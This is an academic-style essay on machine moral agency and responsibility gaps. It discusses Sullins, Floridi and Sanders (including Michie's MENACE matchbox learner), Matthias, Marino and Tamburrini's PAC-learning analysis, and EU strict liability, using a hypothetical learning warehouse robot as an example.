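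Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that earlier control can undermine a robot's autonomy even when nobody controls it continuously. They use an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one. Their dean then has brainwashers secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's, and Beth now works like Ann and approves of it when she reflects. Although the two are now alike in all the relevant psychological respects, Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because Beth's values came from manipulation. Hakli and Mäkelä think that programming a robot is more like this brainwashing than like growing up.

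Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to learning machines too. A robot needs some objective before it can learn anything, and in version D that objective is to shorten delivery times. Version D learned on its own that cutting the corner helps, but it did not choose the objective and cannot give it up. They contrast such a robot with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he begins to have doubts, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. This ability to give up the values one was given explains the difference between children and programmed machines better than the number of causes involved does.

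However, the son's story depends on what he can do now, whereas Beth's depends on where her values came from. Hakli and Mäkelä's official argument, like Beth's story, is about origins. They grant for the sake of argument that a robot might reflect critically on its values and adopt the best-supported ones. Such a robot could presumably drop some of the values its designers gave it, which would make it less like Beth and more like the son. People also have innate wants they did not choose and cannot shed, such as the wish to avoid pain. If having such a want were enough to remove responsibility, people would not be responsible either.

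The word "direct" therefore distinguishes versions B to D from telerobots, but a robot that meets the criterion may still have had its conduct determined by its design. Widening the criterion to exclude all influence through design would make it too strict, because a person whose parents carefully planned her education would fail it.

### Guide dogs and guard dogs

The guide dog comparison is meant to make the robot's independence from its makers easier to accept. The programmer, robot and user in Sullins's account resemble a trainer, dog and blind person. A guide dog is trained and depends heavily on people, but it does more than pass on their decisions. For example, it learns to refuse a command that would take its owner into traffic.

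Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, objects that dogs have a nature before anyone trains them. Dogs of the same breed tend to behave alike even in very different homes, she argues, so training works on dispositions that the trainer did not create. A machine has no such nature, and even the way it learns comes from its designers. She concludes that a guide dog can carry some moral responsibility while a robot cannot. Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, also call the analogy misleading. They stress that robots are entirely human creations and, unlike animals, do not suffer.

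Danaher replies to Johnson and Verdicchio that domesticated animals are not simply natural, since people have bred them selectively for many generations. Engineers start from materials and techniques that others developed, and no individual fully understands the result. Danaher's reply also weakens Balogh's contrast, because her evidence comes from breeds, which people created. An independent nature also seems to be the wrong thing to look for, since a wolf owes less to human beings than a guide dog does, and nobody thinks the wolf deserves more moral credit.

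The difference in sentience matters more, at least for Sullins's suggestion that the dog's own wants and welfare earn it some credit. Danaher doesn't accept that robots could never be sentient, and he wants people to judge by behaviour. But even if a robot could feel, that would mainly affect how people ought to treat it. It wouldn't be enough to make the robot responsible for its actions, since a newborn baby can suffer without being responsible for anything.

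Philosophical Disquisitions also notes that owners could put electrodes in their dogs' brains and stop every attack by remote control, as Delgado stopped the bull. They don't, probably because it would be cruel. The dog's moral status limits how much control people may take over it. Nobody has this scruple about a warehouse robot, so it lacks a controller only because its makers and owners chose that.

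Sullins uses a different dog comparison when he discusses harm. He expects robots in policing and war to make some moral decisions long before they are anyone's moral equals, and he says people should treat them like guard dogs. In his view, the main moral question is whether to own and operate them, and most of the praise or blame belongs to the owners and operators. He already held this view in 2006, and it fits the ordinary reaction of mainly blaming the owner when a guard dog bites a visitor.

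It also makes the guide dog a less helpful example for him. People praise guide dogs, but when a guard dog does harm, they mostly hold its owner responsible. If the praise showed that dogs had a real share of moral responsibility, we would expect them to share the blame for harm too. The praise may be closer to affection, or to encouragement that keeps the dog working well.

### Arkin's objection

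The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected in 2007 that a view like Sullins's "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". Arkin works on armed robots, for which clear responsibility is especially important. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot are responsible because they controlled its beliefs. This argument is limited to robots whose beliefs people can inspect and excludes learning robots, so it applies well to version B but does not cover version D.

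Sullins replies to Arkin only in the later revision. He writes that it will be some time before people meet machines that they recognise as moral equals, but that they must watch how machines develop and grant that status "the moment it is deserved". Almost the same sentence appeared in the 2006 article, where it wasn't a reply to anyone, and Sullins put Arkin's objection in front of it in the revision. This may be why it doesn't quite address Arkin's complaint about complications in assigning blame. Sullins warns instead against recognising moral agents too late.

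The reply is still right that if a robot really were a moral agent, the inconvenience of saying so would be no reason to deny it.

Arkin's argument is stronger, though, for the robots that Sullins expected in the near term. Sullins already gives most of the blame to owners and operators, and he doesn't say who should take the rest. Calling such a robot a partial moral agent would not change whom we should question after an accident.

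Balogh fears that blaming machines could do harm by giving wrongdoers an excuse. She imagines someone killing a spouse for the life insurance by hijacking the spouse's self-driving car, then escaping punishment because people blame the car. Sullins's criterion handles that case well, since a hijacked car is temporarily a telerobot and the hijacker is in direct control. It gives less protection against someone who sets a machine up in advance and lets it run. The warehouse manager could order version D to cut its delivery times regardless of the consequences, go home, and truthfully say that nobody was controlling it when it broke the worker's ankle.

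## Floridi and Sanders: autonomy at a chosen level of description

Sullins's advice to judge a robot at a reasonable level of abstraction goes back to Floridi and Sanders, whose theory of agency depends on that idea. They hold that something is an agent, or a moral agent, only relative to the features an observer has chosen to consider. Their test for autonomy also differs from his. Sullins asks whether anyone is directly controlling the robot, while Floridi and Sanders ask whether it can change without anything in its surroundings triggering the change.

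Floridi and Sanders published the full theory in 2004, though Stahl quotes its main thesis, that artificial agents are legitimate sources of moral and immoral actions, from a 2001 paper of theirs. Floridi restated the theory on his own in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014) and worked through a series of examples.

### Choosing what to observe

Floridi introduces levels of abstraction with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, who might buy it, says that it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original and that the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says that the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, though it could be a motorcycle or even an aeroplane. Each speaker describes it accurately, but by different features.

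An observable is a feature that an observer tracks, together with the values it can take. A level of abstraction is a finite set of observables. Suppose Anne and Ben are discussing the same thing but are interested in different features of it. If Delia joins them and takes an interest in every feature they have mentioned, her level is lower, or more concrete, than either of theirs. An observer using a higher level leaves out more features but need not deny that they exist.

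Floridi thinks that attempts to define "agent" keep failing because people don't first choose a level of description. He takes Alan Turing as his model. Turing first fixed what the judge could observe, a typed conversation and its timing. He then asked what a machine would have to do to pass the test, rather than trying to define intelligence in general.

### States, rules and the three conditions

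At a given level of description, a thing's state is the set of values its observables have at one moment. If an observer describes a traffic light only by its colour, red is one state and green is another. A transition is a change from one state to another, and a transition rule determines the next change, either exactly or with certain probabilities.

Floridi and Sanders set three conditions for being an agent:

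- Interactivity means that the thing and its surroundings can act on each other. A traffic light is interactive if a pedestrian can press a button to make it stop the cars.
- Autonomy is the "ability to change state without stimulus". The traffic light has it if it also changes on a timer when nobody is near.
- Adaptability is the ability to change the transition rules themselves as a result of interactions. An ordinary traffic light lacks it, but one that lengthened its green phase after weeks of long queues would have it.

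Floridi arrives at these conditions by starting with too few observables. If an agent is anything that produces an effect on its surroundings, a person and an earthquake both count as agents. Since earthquakes can hardly be agents, he adds observables until he can distinguish the two.

Whether a change seems to need a stimulus depends on the level of description. If an observer can see a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, the car appears to reach sixty miles an hour by what Floridi calls an internal transition, a change that involves no input or output. An observer who can also see the pedal will see the car respond to the driver's foot. The first observer has reason to call the car autonomous only because the chosen level leaves out the driver.

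### MENACE, the matchbox machine

Floridi's main example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. The British computer scientist Donald Michie built it in the early 1960s from matchboxes and coloured beads. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a machine that always plays first and has one box for each position it can face, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Michie counted 287 boxes, while Chalkdust's *Menace* gives 304.

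Each colour of bead stands for a move. On MENACE's turn, a person finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tips it forward. The beads run down to a V-shaped partition, and the first to arrive determines the move. At the end of the game, the person adjusts every box used in it. After a loss, the person leaves out the bead that determined the move. After a draw, the person puts it back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

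The box for the empty board starts with four beads each for opening in the centre, on a side and in a corner, so the chance of a corner opening is 4/12, or about 33%. If MENACE opens in a corner and wins, the box holds seven corner beads out of fifteen, and the chance rises to 7/15, or about 47%. If it loses, three corner beads out of eleven remain, and the chance falls to 3/11, or about 27%. If it draws, the chance rises to 5/13, or about 38%.

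MENACE's boxes for later moves hold fewer beads, so each result changes them more. The boxes for its fourth move start with one bead for each possible move, so a single defeat removes the losing move permanently. Michie designed it this way because a late move probably affects the outcome more than an early one.

Floridi considers MENACE at three levels of abstraction. At all three it is interactive, since it and its opponent respond to each other's moves.

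| What the observer can see | Autonomous? | Adaptive? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board during a single game | Yes | No | No |
| The boards and results of a whole tournament | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tournament, plus the boxes, beads and written rules | Yes | No | No |

An observer of a single game cannot tell how MENACE picks its moves or whether its way of picking them changes. Michie plotted the results of MENACE's first tournament as a line that dropped one step for a defeat and rose one for a draw and three for a win, so its slope measured how well the machine was playing. An observer with such a record of a whole tournament can infer that the rule behind the moves is changing.

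Floridi says that an observer who can see inside the boxes discovers that MENACE always followed the same rule, which was to draw a bead at random from the matching box and to add or remove beads at the end of the game. Only the contents of the boxes changed, and those are part of the machine's state. Since MENACE does not change its transition rule at this level of description, it is not adaptive and so not an agent.

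This verdict is hard to reconcile with what Floridi says when he introduces adaptability. If a thing stores its transition rules in its internal state, he says, and the observer can see them there, adaptability may follow from the other two conditions. MENACE stores its odds in its beads, so by that remark, opening the boxes should make it easier to call the machine adaptive.

The "yes" for autonomy is questionable too. MENACE never replies until its opponent has moved, so it is a poor example of a system that changes without a stimulus. Floridi seems to count it as autonomous because, as far as the observer can tell, the opponent's move doesn't determine the machine's reply. But which bead arrives first depends on how the beads lay and how the person shook the box. Floridi notes that transitions typically look undetermined because the chosen level leaves out whatever would determine them.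 Calling a system autonomous may therefore partly reflect what the observer doesn't know.

### Hiding the code

Floridi treats MENACE as representative of machine learning in general. He accepts that a learning program is therefore an agent at the level of a user who sees only what it does, but not at the level of someone who can read its code. He thinks the user's level is appropriate for most current software because its makers prevent users from reading the code. In his view, the moral accountability of software became a pressing question only once people began downloading programs whose files they could not see.

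It follows that hiding a robot's code can turn it from a non-agent into an agent. If a company published the code, the robot would stop being an agent for everyone who read it but would still be one for a customer who had not, even though neither the robot nor its behaviour had changed.

To a worker who watches version D of the warehouse robot for several months, it is an agent because it is interactive, moves off without prompting and gradually changes how it takes corners. To an engineer who can see its weights and the fixed procedure that adjusts them, it is like MENACE with the boxes open. Version C's rules never change after sale, so neither the worker nor the engineer would call it adaptive.

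Version A, the telerobot that fails Sullins's test, is a harder case. Suppose the worker doesn't know about the person in the control room. She sees a robot that stops for people, sets off when nothing around it has changed, and drives more smoothly over the weeks, because the operator is getting used to the building. At her level of description, version A meets all three conditions.

MENACE itself has a hidden operator of this kind, since the tournament record leaves out the person who shakes the boxes and changes the beads. Unlike the operator of version A, this person is dispensable, because Michie also had a computer simulate the machine at about a game a second.

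A defender of the theory would presumably say that the worker's level is a bad one and that a better level would include the radio signals. This is sensible, but then we need to know who is controlling the robot before we can choose the right level.

Floridi holds that most things do not qualify as agents at any level of description, however much it leaves out. One of his examples is a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. However little one knows about the strip, it doesn't appear to learn. Things that change are more likely to count as agents only because details are left out. Floridi discusses SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when a structure vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. An observer who sees only the electrical changes finds the paint autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive. If the observer also has the data on vibrations,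 Floridi calls the paint an agent. Once the observer has a model of how the paint works, the paint no longer counts as an agent, because the vibrations directly determine the changes.

### Can we rank the levels?

Floridi expects the objection that his theory allows any description at all. He replies that several descriptions of a thing can be correct without being equally good. People can rank levels of description by how informative or coherent they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. They can also fairly compare two analyses made at the same level.

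The reply answers someone who thinks all descriptions are equally good, but it doesn't establish which level settles whether a machine is a moral agent. Floridi ranks levels by how well they meet a specification, and someone has to choose the specification. Ben's level is best for repairing the car, and Carole's for insuring it. For MENACE, the level that shows the inside of the boxes is more informative and has more explanatory power, since it includes everything a tournament spectator sees and also explains why the results improve. If those standards decided the matter, neither MENACE nor version D would be an agent.

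Floridi could give a better answer. He insists from the start that the right level of description must be one at which human beings qualify, because they are the standard moral agents. He also mentions followers of Thomas Hobbes who expect that science will one day model a person as an automaton with known states and rules. If they are right, a full enough description of Anne's brain would show that her learning, like MENACE's, is an update of her internal state. She would then fail the adaptability condition too, so anyone who wants to count Anne as an agent can't insist on the lowest level.

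This is a good reason to distrust the verdict on the open boxes, but it does not show that the tournament level is the right one. We could instead reject the assumption that a system stops being adaptive once someone sees how it works. After MENACE wins with a corner opening, its chance of opening in the corner rises from 4/12 to 7/15, whether or not an observer can see the mechanism.

The best level may depend on what we want to do. A warehouse manager deciding whether to withdraw version D needs to know how it has been driving and whether it is getting worse, and the worker's level is enough for that. An investigator who wants to know whether the makers could have prevented the accident needs the designer's level, which includes the code. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use this level in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* to argue that designers remain responsible.

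### Moral agents without blame

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent capable of action that can cause moral good or evil. Whether a machine qualifies depends almost entirely on the three conditions for being an agent, because once it meets them, the ability to do harm is enough to make it a moral agent. At the worker's level, version D is a moral agent because it can break people's ankles, while version C, which can break them just as badly, isn't one because it no longer learns.

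Floridi and Sanders can require so little of a moral agent because, in their terms, an agent can be accountable for an act without being responsible for it. Floridi says responsibility also requires the right intentional states, which are mental states about something, such as beliefs and intentions. He considers it ridiculous to blame a piece of software.

Floridi illustrates the separation of accountability from responsibility with Oedipus, who tried hard not to kill his father and killed him anyway. Floridi counts him as accountable, because he was the source of the evil, but not as responsible. But Oedipus is an odd model for a machine. He has an excuse, because he did not know who his victim was, and he could understand and regret what he had done when he found out. Floridi himself distinguishes cases where blame would be unfair from cases where it would make no sense, and Oedipus belongs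 in the first group while a spam filter belongs in the second. Floridi's other example is closer to the case of a machine. Parents morally assess a small child's behaviour before the child is responsible for it, though they do so partly to help the child become responsible.

The theory also has a mathematical test for whether an agent is good or evil. The test uses a function of the observables, called a threshold function, and a maximum value for it, called the tolerance. The agent is good as long as the function never exceeds the tolerance. For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. Floridi also applies the test to MENACE, which learns to play noughts and crosses. If a company sold a computer game with MENACE as the opponent, and MENACE still lost after enough time to learn, players would win too easily and the game might fail in the market.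 He concludes that the software would be behaving unethically. Floridi says that human beings set the tolerance by their own ethical judgement, so the machine has no part in deciding what counts as good.

The practical consequences are modest. Floridi proposes modifying, disconnecting or deleting immoral software, and engineers already do all three with faulty programs.

Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for any component of a network that has moral implications, as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artifacts. The term covers both version C and version D. An investigator can use it to record that the robot mattered morally without suggesting that it resembles a person. Floridi could answer that "factor" doesn't separate things that learn from things that don't. That difference affects how people should handle a machine, since a learning machine can become dangerous after passing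 its safety tests. But we could mark the difference by calling version D a learning machine.

### H and W

In his most direct argument for including machines, Floridi asks the reader to imagine watching two entities, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both respond to a patient's presence by recording facts about her health. Both can change their own states without a stimulus, for example when they make flexible decisions about the room's temperature. Both revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her.

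Floridi says that H and W are both moral agents, and then reveals that one is a human being and the other a machine. He argues that a reader who can't tell which is which must agree that the class of moral agents includes machines.

The argument shows that it is a prejudice to call both of them moral agents and then, without a reason, change one's mind on learning what they are made of. But there may well be a reason. Two banknotes can look identical on a security camera even though one is forged, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from. Similarly, the chosen level of description is enough to judge moral agency only if it includes everything that matters to moral agency, and a critic of the theory denies that it does.

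Floridi answers four versions of that criticism. The first is that machines have no goals. He replies that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and that both H and W could display it. The second is that machines have no intentions. He replies that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states, human or otherwise. The third is that machines are not free. He replies that they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. The fourth is that machines are not responsible for what they do. He concedes this but denies that a moral agent has to be responsible.

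The answer about intentions is the most persuasive, because we do judge other people from the outside. But we don't judge them from silent video, even a month of it. If a nurse gives a patient a fatal injection, we ask her what she thought was in the syringe. A court would want to know whether anyone had told her, who it was, and whether she had a motive. These are also observations, but at a lower level of description than the camera's. Floridi would say that they bear on her responsibility and not on whether she is a moral agent, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but much less surprising.

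The answer about freedom conflicts with what Floridi says about MENACE. He describes H and W as not simply following orders or predetermined instructions, which a camera could not show. If the machine works like MENACE, anyone who read its code would find that it was "simply following rules", as Floridi says of such software. So his description is true of the machine only while we can't see its code. The claim that the machine could have chosen differently has the same weakness, since at the camera's level we know only that we can't predict what it will choose.

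A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) defends the three conditions by reading them more modestly, as technical notions phrased so that engineers can use them. On this reading, "moral agency" just means the ability to perform actions that can cause good or evil, regardless of who decides what is good or evil. The definition lets people plan and discuss the design of machines without claiming that those machines are essentially like human moral agents. This seems the best way to save the theory, but it greatly weakens the comparison between H and W, because the human and the machine would then be moral agents only in a sense that leaves out much of what makes the human a moral agent.

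The modest reading is also easy to forget. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) correctly reports that Floridi and Sanders think AI systems could be accountable for moral action, but then calls this a "strong claim about moral responsibility", even though Floridi and Sanders deny that machines are responsible. Even careful writers can conflate accountability with responsibility, and a company's lawyer could do so deliberately.

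### Independence from the surroundings, not from the programmers

Floridi motivates the theory by pointing to machines that can perform morally relevant actions "independently of the humans who created them". But his autonomy condition requires only independence from stimuli in the surroundings, which a machine can have while its makers determine everything it does. An alarm clock that rings at seven changes state without any stimulus at the time, but it rings then because its owner set it and its manufacturer built it to ring at the time set.

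The reverse is also possible. A judge may rule only when someone brings a case, so that every ruling responds to a stimulus, and still decide each case by her own view of the law. In a debate about whether a robot's acts are its own, independence in what it decides matters more than independence in when it acts.

Adaptability comes closer to independence from programmers, since a machine that changes its rules may end up with some that nobody wrote. Michie decided what MENACE would learn from, though not how often it should open in the corner after fifty games. In its first tournament it gained a bead for a draw, because he considered a draw a good result. He later changed the computer version to measure each result against the average of past ones, so that a draw would count as a success for a program that usually lost and as a failure for one that usually won. Oliver Child, who wrote the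 Chalkdust article, built a MENACE and trained a computer version against a perfect player. It lost so often that the box for the empty board ran out of beads, and it could no longer start a game. Child put more beads in that box, which solved the problem but made the machine learn more slowly. Such changes don't affect whether MENACE meets the three conditions, because the conditions don't cover who chose the beads.

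Floridi has a separate argument about programmers. Large teams write software, often with parts from elsewhere and tools that generate code, and the programs then interact in ways that nobody foresaw. He concludes that we can't always find a human being who is accountable, and that counting the software as accountable solves the problem. Stahl reports a similar argument, that ascribing responsibility to computers is a manageable solution when people can't reduce what machines do to what humans did. As with the Therac-25, though, being unable to identify who is at fault doesn't make the machine a moral agent. Floridi also mentions software that adapts, which raises a different difficulty, because even a programmer who wrote every line alone might not know what it would do.

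## Learning machines that their designers cannot predict

A learning machine can surprise even a designer who knows every line of its original program, because some of what determines its behaviour is added later. Matthias argues that such machines create a responsibility gap, because the people around them lose the control that would make it fair to blame those people for what the machines do. In his view, this loss of control results from how the machines work and occurs even when everyone has been careful.

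### What an operating manual does

According to Matthias, responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the operator because the operating manual describes how the machine will respond to what she does. She accepts that responsibility by switching the machine on.

Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that avoids obstacles by itself, as Pathfinder did, but also learns from the ground it covers. After crossing a stretch of terrain, it stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how hard it was to cross. The vehicle uses these estimates to decide whether to drive around ground that looks similar, but one day it drives into a hole.

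The operator gave no command that sent the vehicle there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, since ground that looks similar usually is similar. The decision also depended on images that the vehicle collected after landing, which were not part of the program. In Matthias's simpler Mars case, the technician's excuse was a sandstorm and a slow radio link, but here the vehicle can be lost without any such bad luck.

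Matthias also discusses the lifts in an office tower. Adaptive lifts, already in regular use in 2004, learn a building's traffic patterns to reduce waiting times. If there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there and then stop doing so when it ends, so their learning can't finish before delivery. Suppose such a lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually reach the shortest possible overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias therefore thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

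This case is less clear than the one on Mars, because overall waiting time can fall while one person waits much longer. A change that saves 2,000 passengers three seconds each saves 100 minutes in total, so it can make the executive wait an extra half hour and still be an improvement by the lifts' measure. Even a perfectly trained lift might have left her there. The problem would then be the goal that people gave it, and a fixed limit on how long any call may go unanswered might have prevented her long wait.

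Matthias concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual. He treats this as a separate point, but it is awkward for his account. If the manufacturer warns in the manual that the lifts learn by trial and error and will occasionally strand someone, stranding someone is part of normal operation. An owner who read the warning and switched the lifts on seems to have accepted the risk. Matthias could answer that a general warning doesn't help the owner avoid any particular mistake, whereas a specific one like "keep the candle away from curtains" does. This is fair, but it assumes that responsibility requires control over each event.

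### How designers lose control

Matthias describes a series of programming techniques that gradually turn the programmer from a coder into a "creator of software organisms". In traditional programming, which produced version B of the warehouse robot, a person writes every statement. Anyone with the skill can read and check the program, and every error is the programmer's.

Expert systems store knowledge as explicit rules, such as rules for diagnosing motor faults. People write the rules, but the system itself determines how to combine them, and the programmer may not know the order it uses. Matthias does not think this matters much, because people can still read and correct the rules.

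A neural network has no rules to read, so its trainers can find out what it has learned only by giving it test inputs and looking at the outputs. Matthias compares this to using examinations to find out what is in other people's heads. A network can also learn distinctions that its trainers could not state as rules. Version C is a machine of this kind.

With reinforcement learning, as in version D, the network keeps changing, so the test results also go out of date. The designer also has to permit some errors.

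In genetic programming, the designer starts with a large population of random programs, deletes those that do badly at a task and recombines the successful ones over many generations, which produces a program that no person wrote. The designer of a neural network at least chooses its layout and what its inputs and outputs mean, but Matthias thinks the designer loses even this minimal control in genetic programming. The designer still chooses the test that a program must pass to survive.

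Finally, Matthias considers autonomous agents, meaning programs that move through the internet and robots that move through the physical world. Their makers can't see them act and may not learn of a fault until it is too late to step in.

Matthias presents all this as a steady loss of control, but designers are losing several kinds of control. Someone who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned, while someone who sends out a mobile agent can't easily intervene. A space probe with a fixed program is hard to stop even though its behavior is easy to predict, and the owner of a laptop can easily shut down a learning program whose behavior is hard to predict. Matthias's argument depends mainly on prediction, so a machine's distance adds less to it than he suggests.

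### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. To have enough control over a machine, a person must be able to predict what it will do in normal use and act on the prediction.
3. No designer, manufacturer or operator can predict everything that a learning machine will do in normal use.
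4. So a learning machine will do some things that nobody controls enough to be responsible for them.
5. Society will not give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot do jobs such as planetary exploration and traffic control.
6. So there will be harms for which it would be unjust to hold any person responsible.

The harms described in the conclusion make up the responsibility gap. Matthias also considers having a human expert supervise every machine, but he thinks this is often impossible because the machine may have information that the supervisor lacks. It may also act too fast to supervise, as when one program runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

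The third premise is hard to deny if it is about single acts. The second is more doubtful, because it depends on how exact the prediction has to be. In Matthias's candle example, a man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is fully responsible for the fire. He knew that candles can set fire to things, but he did not predict that a draught would blow the curtain into the flame that evening. Matthias evidently thinks this general knowledge is enough for responsibility. If it is, the makers of version D may also know enough to be responsible.

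### What learning theory can promise

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, ask what a manufacturer could guarantee about a learning robot. They start with the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which studies when a learner can get close to the right rule from randomly chosen examples with a reasonable amount of computing. "Approximately correct" means that the learned rule is wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases, ε. "Probably" means that the chance of an unlucky set of examples leading to a worse rule is at most δ.

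Suppose a warehouse robot has to learn when it may drive past a packing station. It senses ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone is standing nearby and whether the floor is wet. Each possible rule either requires a feature to be present, requires it to be absent or ignores it. With three options for each of ten features, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules. This set of rules is called H, and |H| is their number. If one of the rules is correct, and the robot picks any rule that fits all its examples, then m examples are enough when

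m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

The formula works because a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases, is unlikely to fit many examples. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most |H|e^(−εm). The formula gives the number of examples that brings this bound down to δ.

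For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The two logarithms are about 10.99 and 4.61, and their sum divided by 0.05 is about 311.8, so 312 examples are enough.

That is a strong guarantee for so few examples, but it doesn't specify which 5% of cases the robot will get wrong, or how badly, which is what the worker at the packing station most needs to know. One rule might make the robot stop needlessly when the floor is wet, and another might make it drive on when someone is crouching to pick up a box. If these situations are equally common, the two rules are equally good by the formula. Marino and Tamburrini write more generally that nothing in the theory prevents the rare errors from being disastrous. More examples would make the errors rarer, but the guarantee would still not specify what they are or how serious they could be.

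The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real tasks often don't meet. The correct rule, or something very close to it, has to be among those the learner considers. But as Marino and Tamburrini point out, when a program learns to recognise tigers from photographs, nobody can write down the rule it should be approximating, and some photographs may be mislabelled. The examples must also resemble the cases the machine will meet later. Version D makes this difficult because changing its route also changes the situations it encounters.

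Developers usually train a system on some examples and test it on others. A good result is evidence that the system will do well on new cases, but the system may still have adapted too closely to the examples its developers happened to collect, which is called overfitting. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment with decision trees, programs that classify things by a series of questions, in which overfitting reduced accuracy by 10% to 25% on most problems. Developers have to assume that their examples are representative, and justifying that assumption is as hard as solving the philosophical problem of induction, which is how to justify using past experience to predict the future. Everyone who relies on experience has that problem, so neither robot makers nor the makers of ordinary products, such as bridges, can be certain how their products will perform.

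Marino and Tamburrini overstate a 1988 result by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant when they write that not even rules made of two lists of conditions joined by "or" are PAC-learnable. An example of such a rule is "go if the aisle is empty and the floor is dry, or if the load is light and the speed is low". The result concerns learners that must state their answer in that same form. It also rests on the unproven assumption that RP ≠ NP, which means roughly that fast methods using random choices cannot solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

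The robot could instead learn the same rule as four conditions that must all hold:

- The aisle is empty or the load is light.
- The aisle is empty or the speed is low.
- The floor is dry or the load is light.
- The floor is dry or the speed is low.

A learner that is allowed to state its answer in this form can learn all such rules efficiently. The correction doesn't affect Marino and Tamburrini's main point, since a robot that learns such a rule efficiently can still make rare and terrible mistakes.

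### Parents, pet owners and producers

Marino and Tamburrini agree with Matthias that makers may be unable to predict a learning robot. They deny that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because some kinds of responsibility do not require control. The law already holds parents responsible for some of the damage their children do, pet owners for their animals and factory owners for their workers. Producers are responsible for harm to consumers because they expect to profit, on the old principle that whoever takes the benefits should also take the burdens. In such cases people first ask what damage society can tolerate and who should pay for it, rather than who controlled the event.

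These examples don't support the point equally well. The parents whom Marino and Tamburrini describe have failed to educate or supervise their children properly, which was wrong and within their control. The producer is a better example, since a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong.

European law now applies this approach to software. As Product Law Perspective (2026) explains, a new EU directive makes software developers and providers of AI systems strictly liable for their products, as the makers of physical goods already were. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under strict liability, the worker with the broken ankle would not have to show that the makers of version D could have foreseen the shortcut, but she would still have to show that the robot was defective. The text from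 the Council of the EU also leaves in place national rules that make operators strictly liable for damage caused by genetically engineered organisms. These organisms are a close parallel to learning machines because they may also do what nobody planned.

Laws like these can close the legal gap, but Matthias was also asking who is to blame. Marino and Tamburrini write that the alleged gap "concerns moral responsibility ascriptions only", which concedes that there may be a moral gap, yet they conclude that there are no responsibility gaps at all. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that an injured person can be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

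Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias's problem a "culpability gap" and warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will be enough. They fear that people who can't be blamed will take less care, and that victims will have nobody to direct their resentment at. Liability addresses the first worry fairly well, since a company that has to pay for every broken ankle has a good reason to prevent them. It does less about the second, because the injured worker may have all her medical bills paid and still want to know whether anyone wronged her.

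When a learning machine does something its designers could not predict, it may be that nobody is responsible, and that isn't always bad. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, Danaher suggests that responsibility gaps can sometimes be a good thing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors had to decide which of several patients got a ventilator when there was little reason to prefer one over another. Leaving such a decision to an AI system might spare the doctors a moral burden. Matthias replied that this would be worse than rolling dice, because dice are neutral, whereas an AI system's decisions rest on the values of the society that produced it. If he is right, people can shape a machine's decisions in general even when they can't predict any one of them.

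### Predicting one collision and predicting how many

An insurance company can predict roughly how many of its customers will crash their cars this year, but not which ones. The makers of a learning machine may be in the same position. Matthias briefly considers this kind of knowledge and dismisses it. He writes that even if we knew that 97% of lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, this would not guarantee against errors, and so would not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

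He is right that it is no guarantee, but it can still affect who is to blame. Suppose a manager knows that version D hits someone once in every 100,000 trips, and her robots make 2,000 trips a day. She should expect a collision about every fifty days. She doesn't know when it will happen or who will be hurt, but that is a poor excuse for saying nothing and leaving the robots running. If the rate were one in a billion trips, she should expect a collision about once in 1,400 years, and running them might be quite reasonable.

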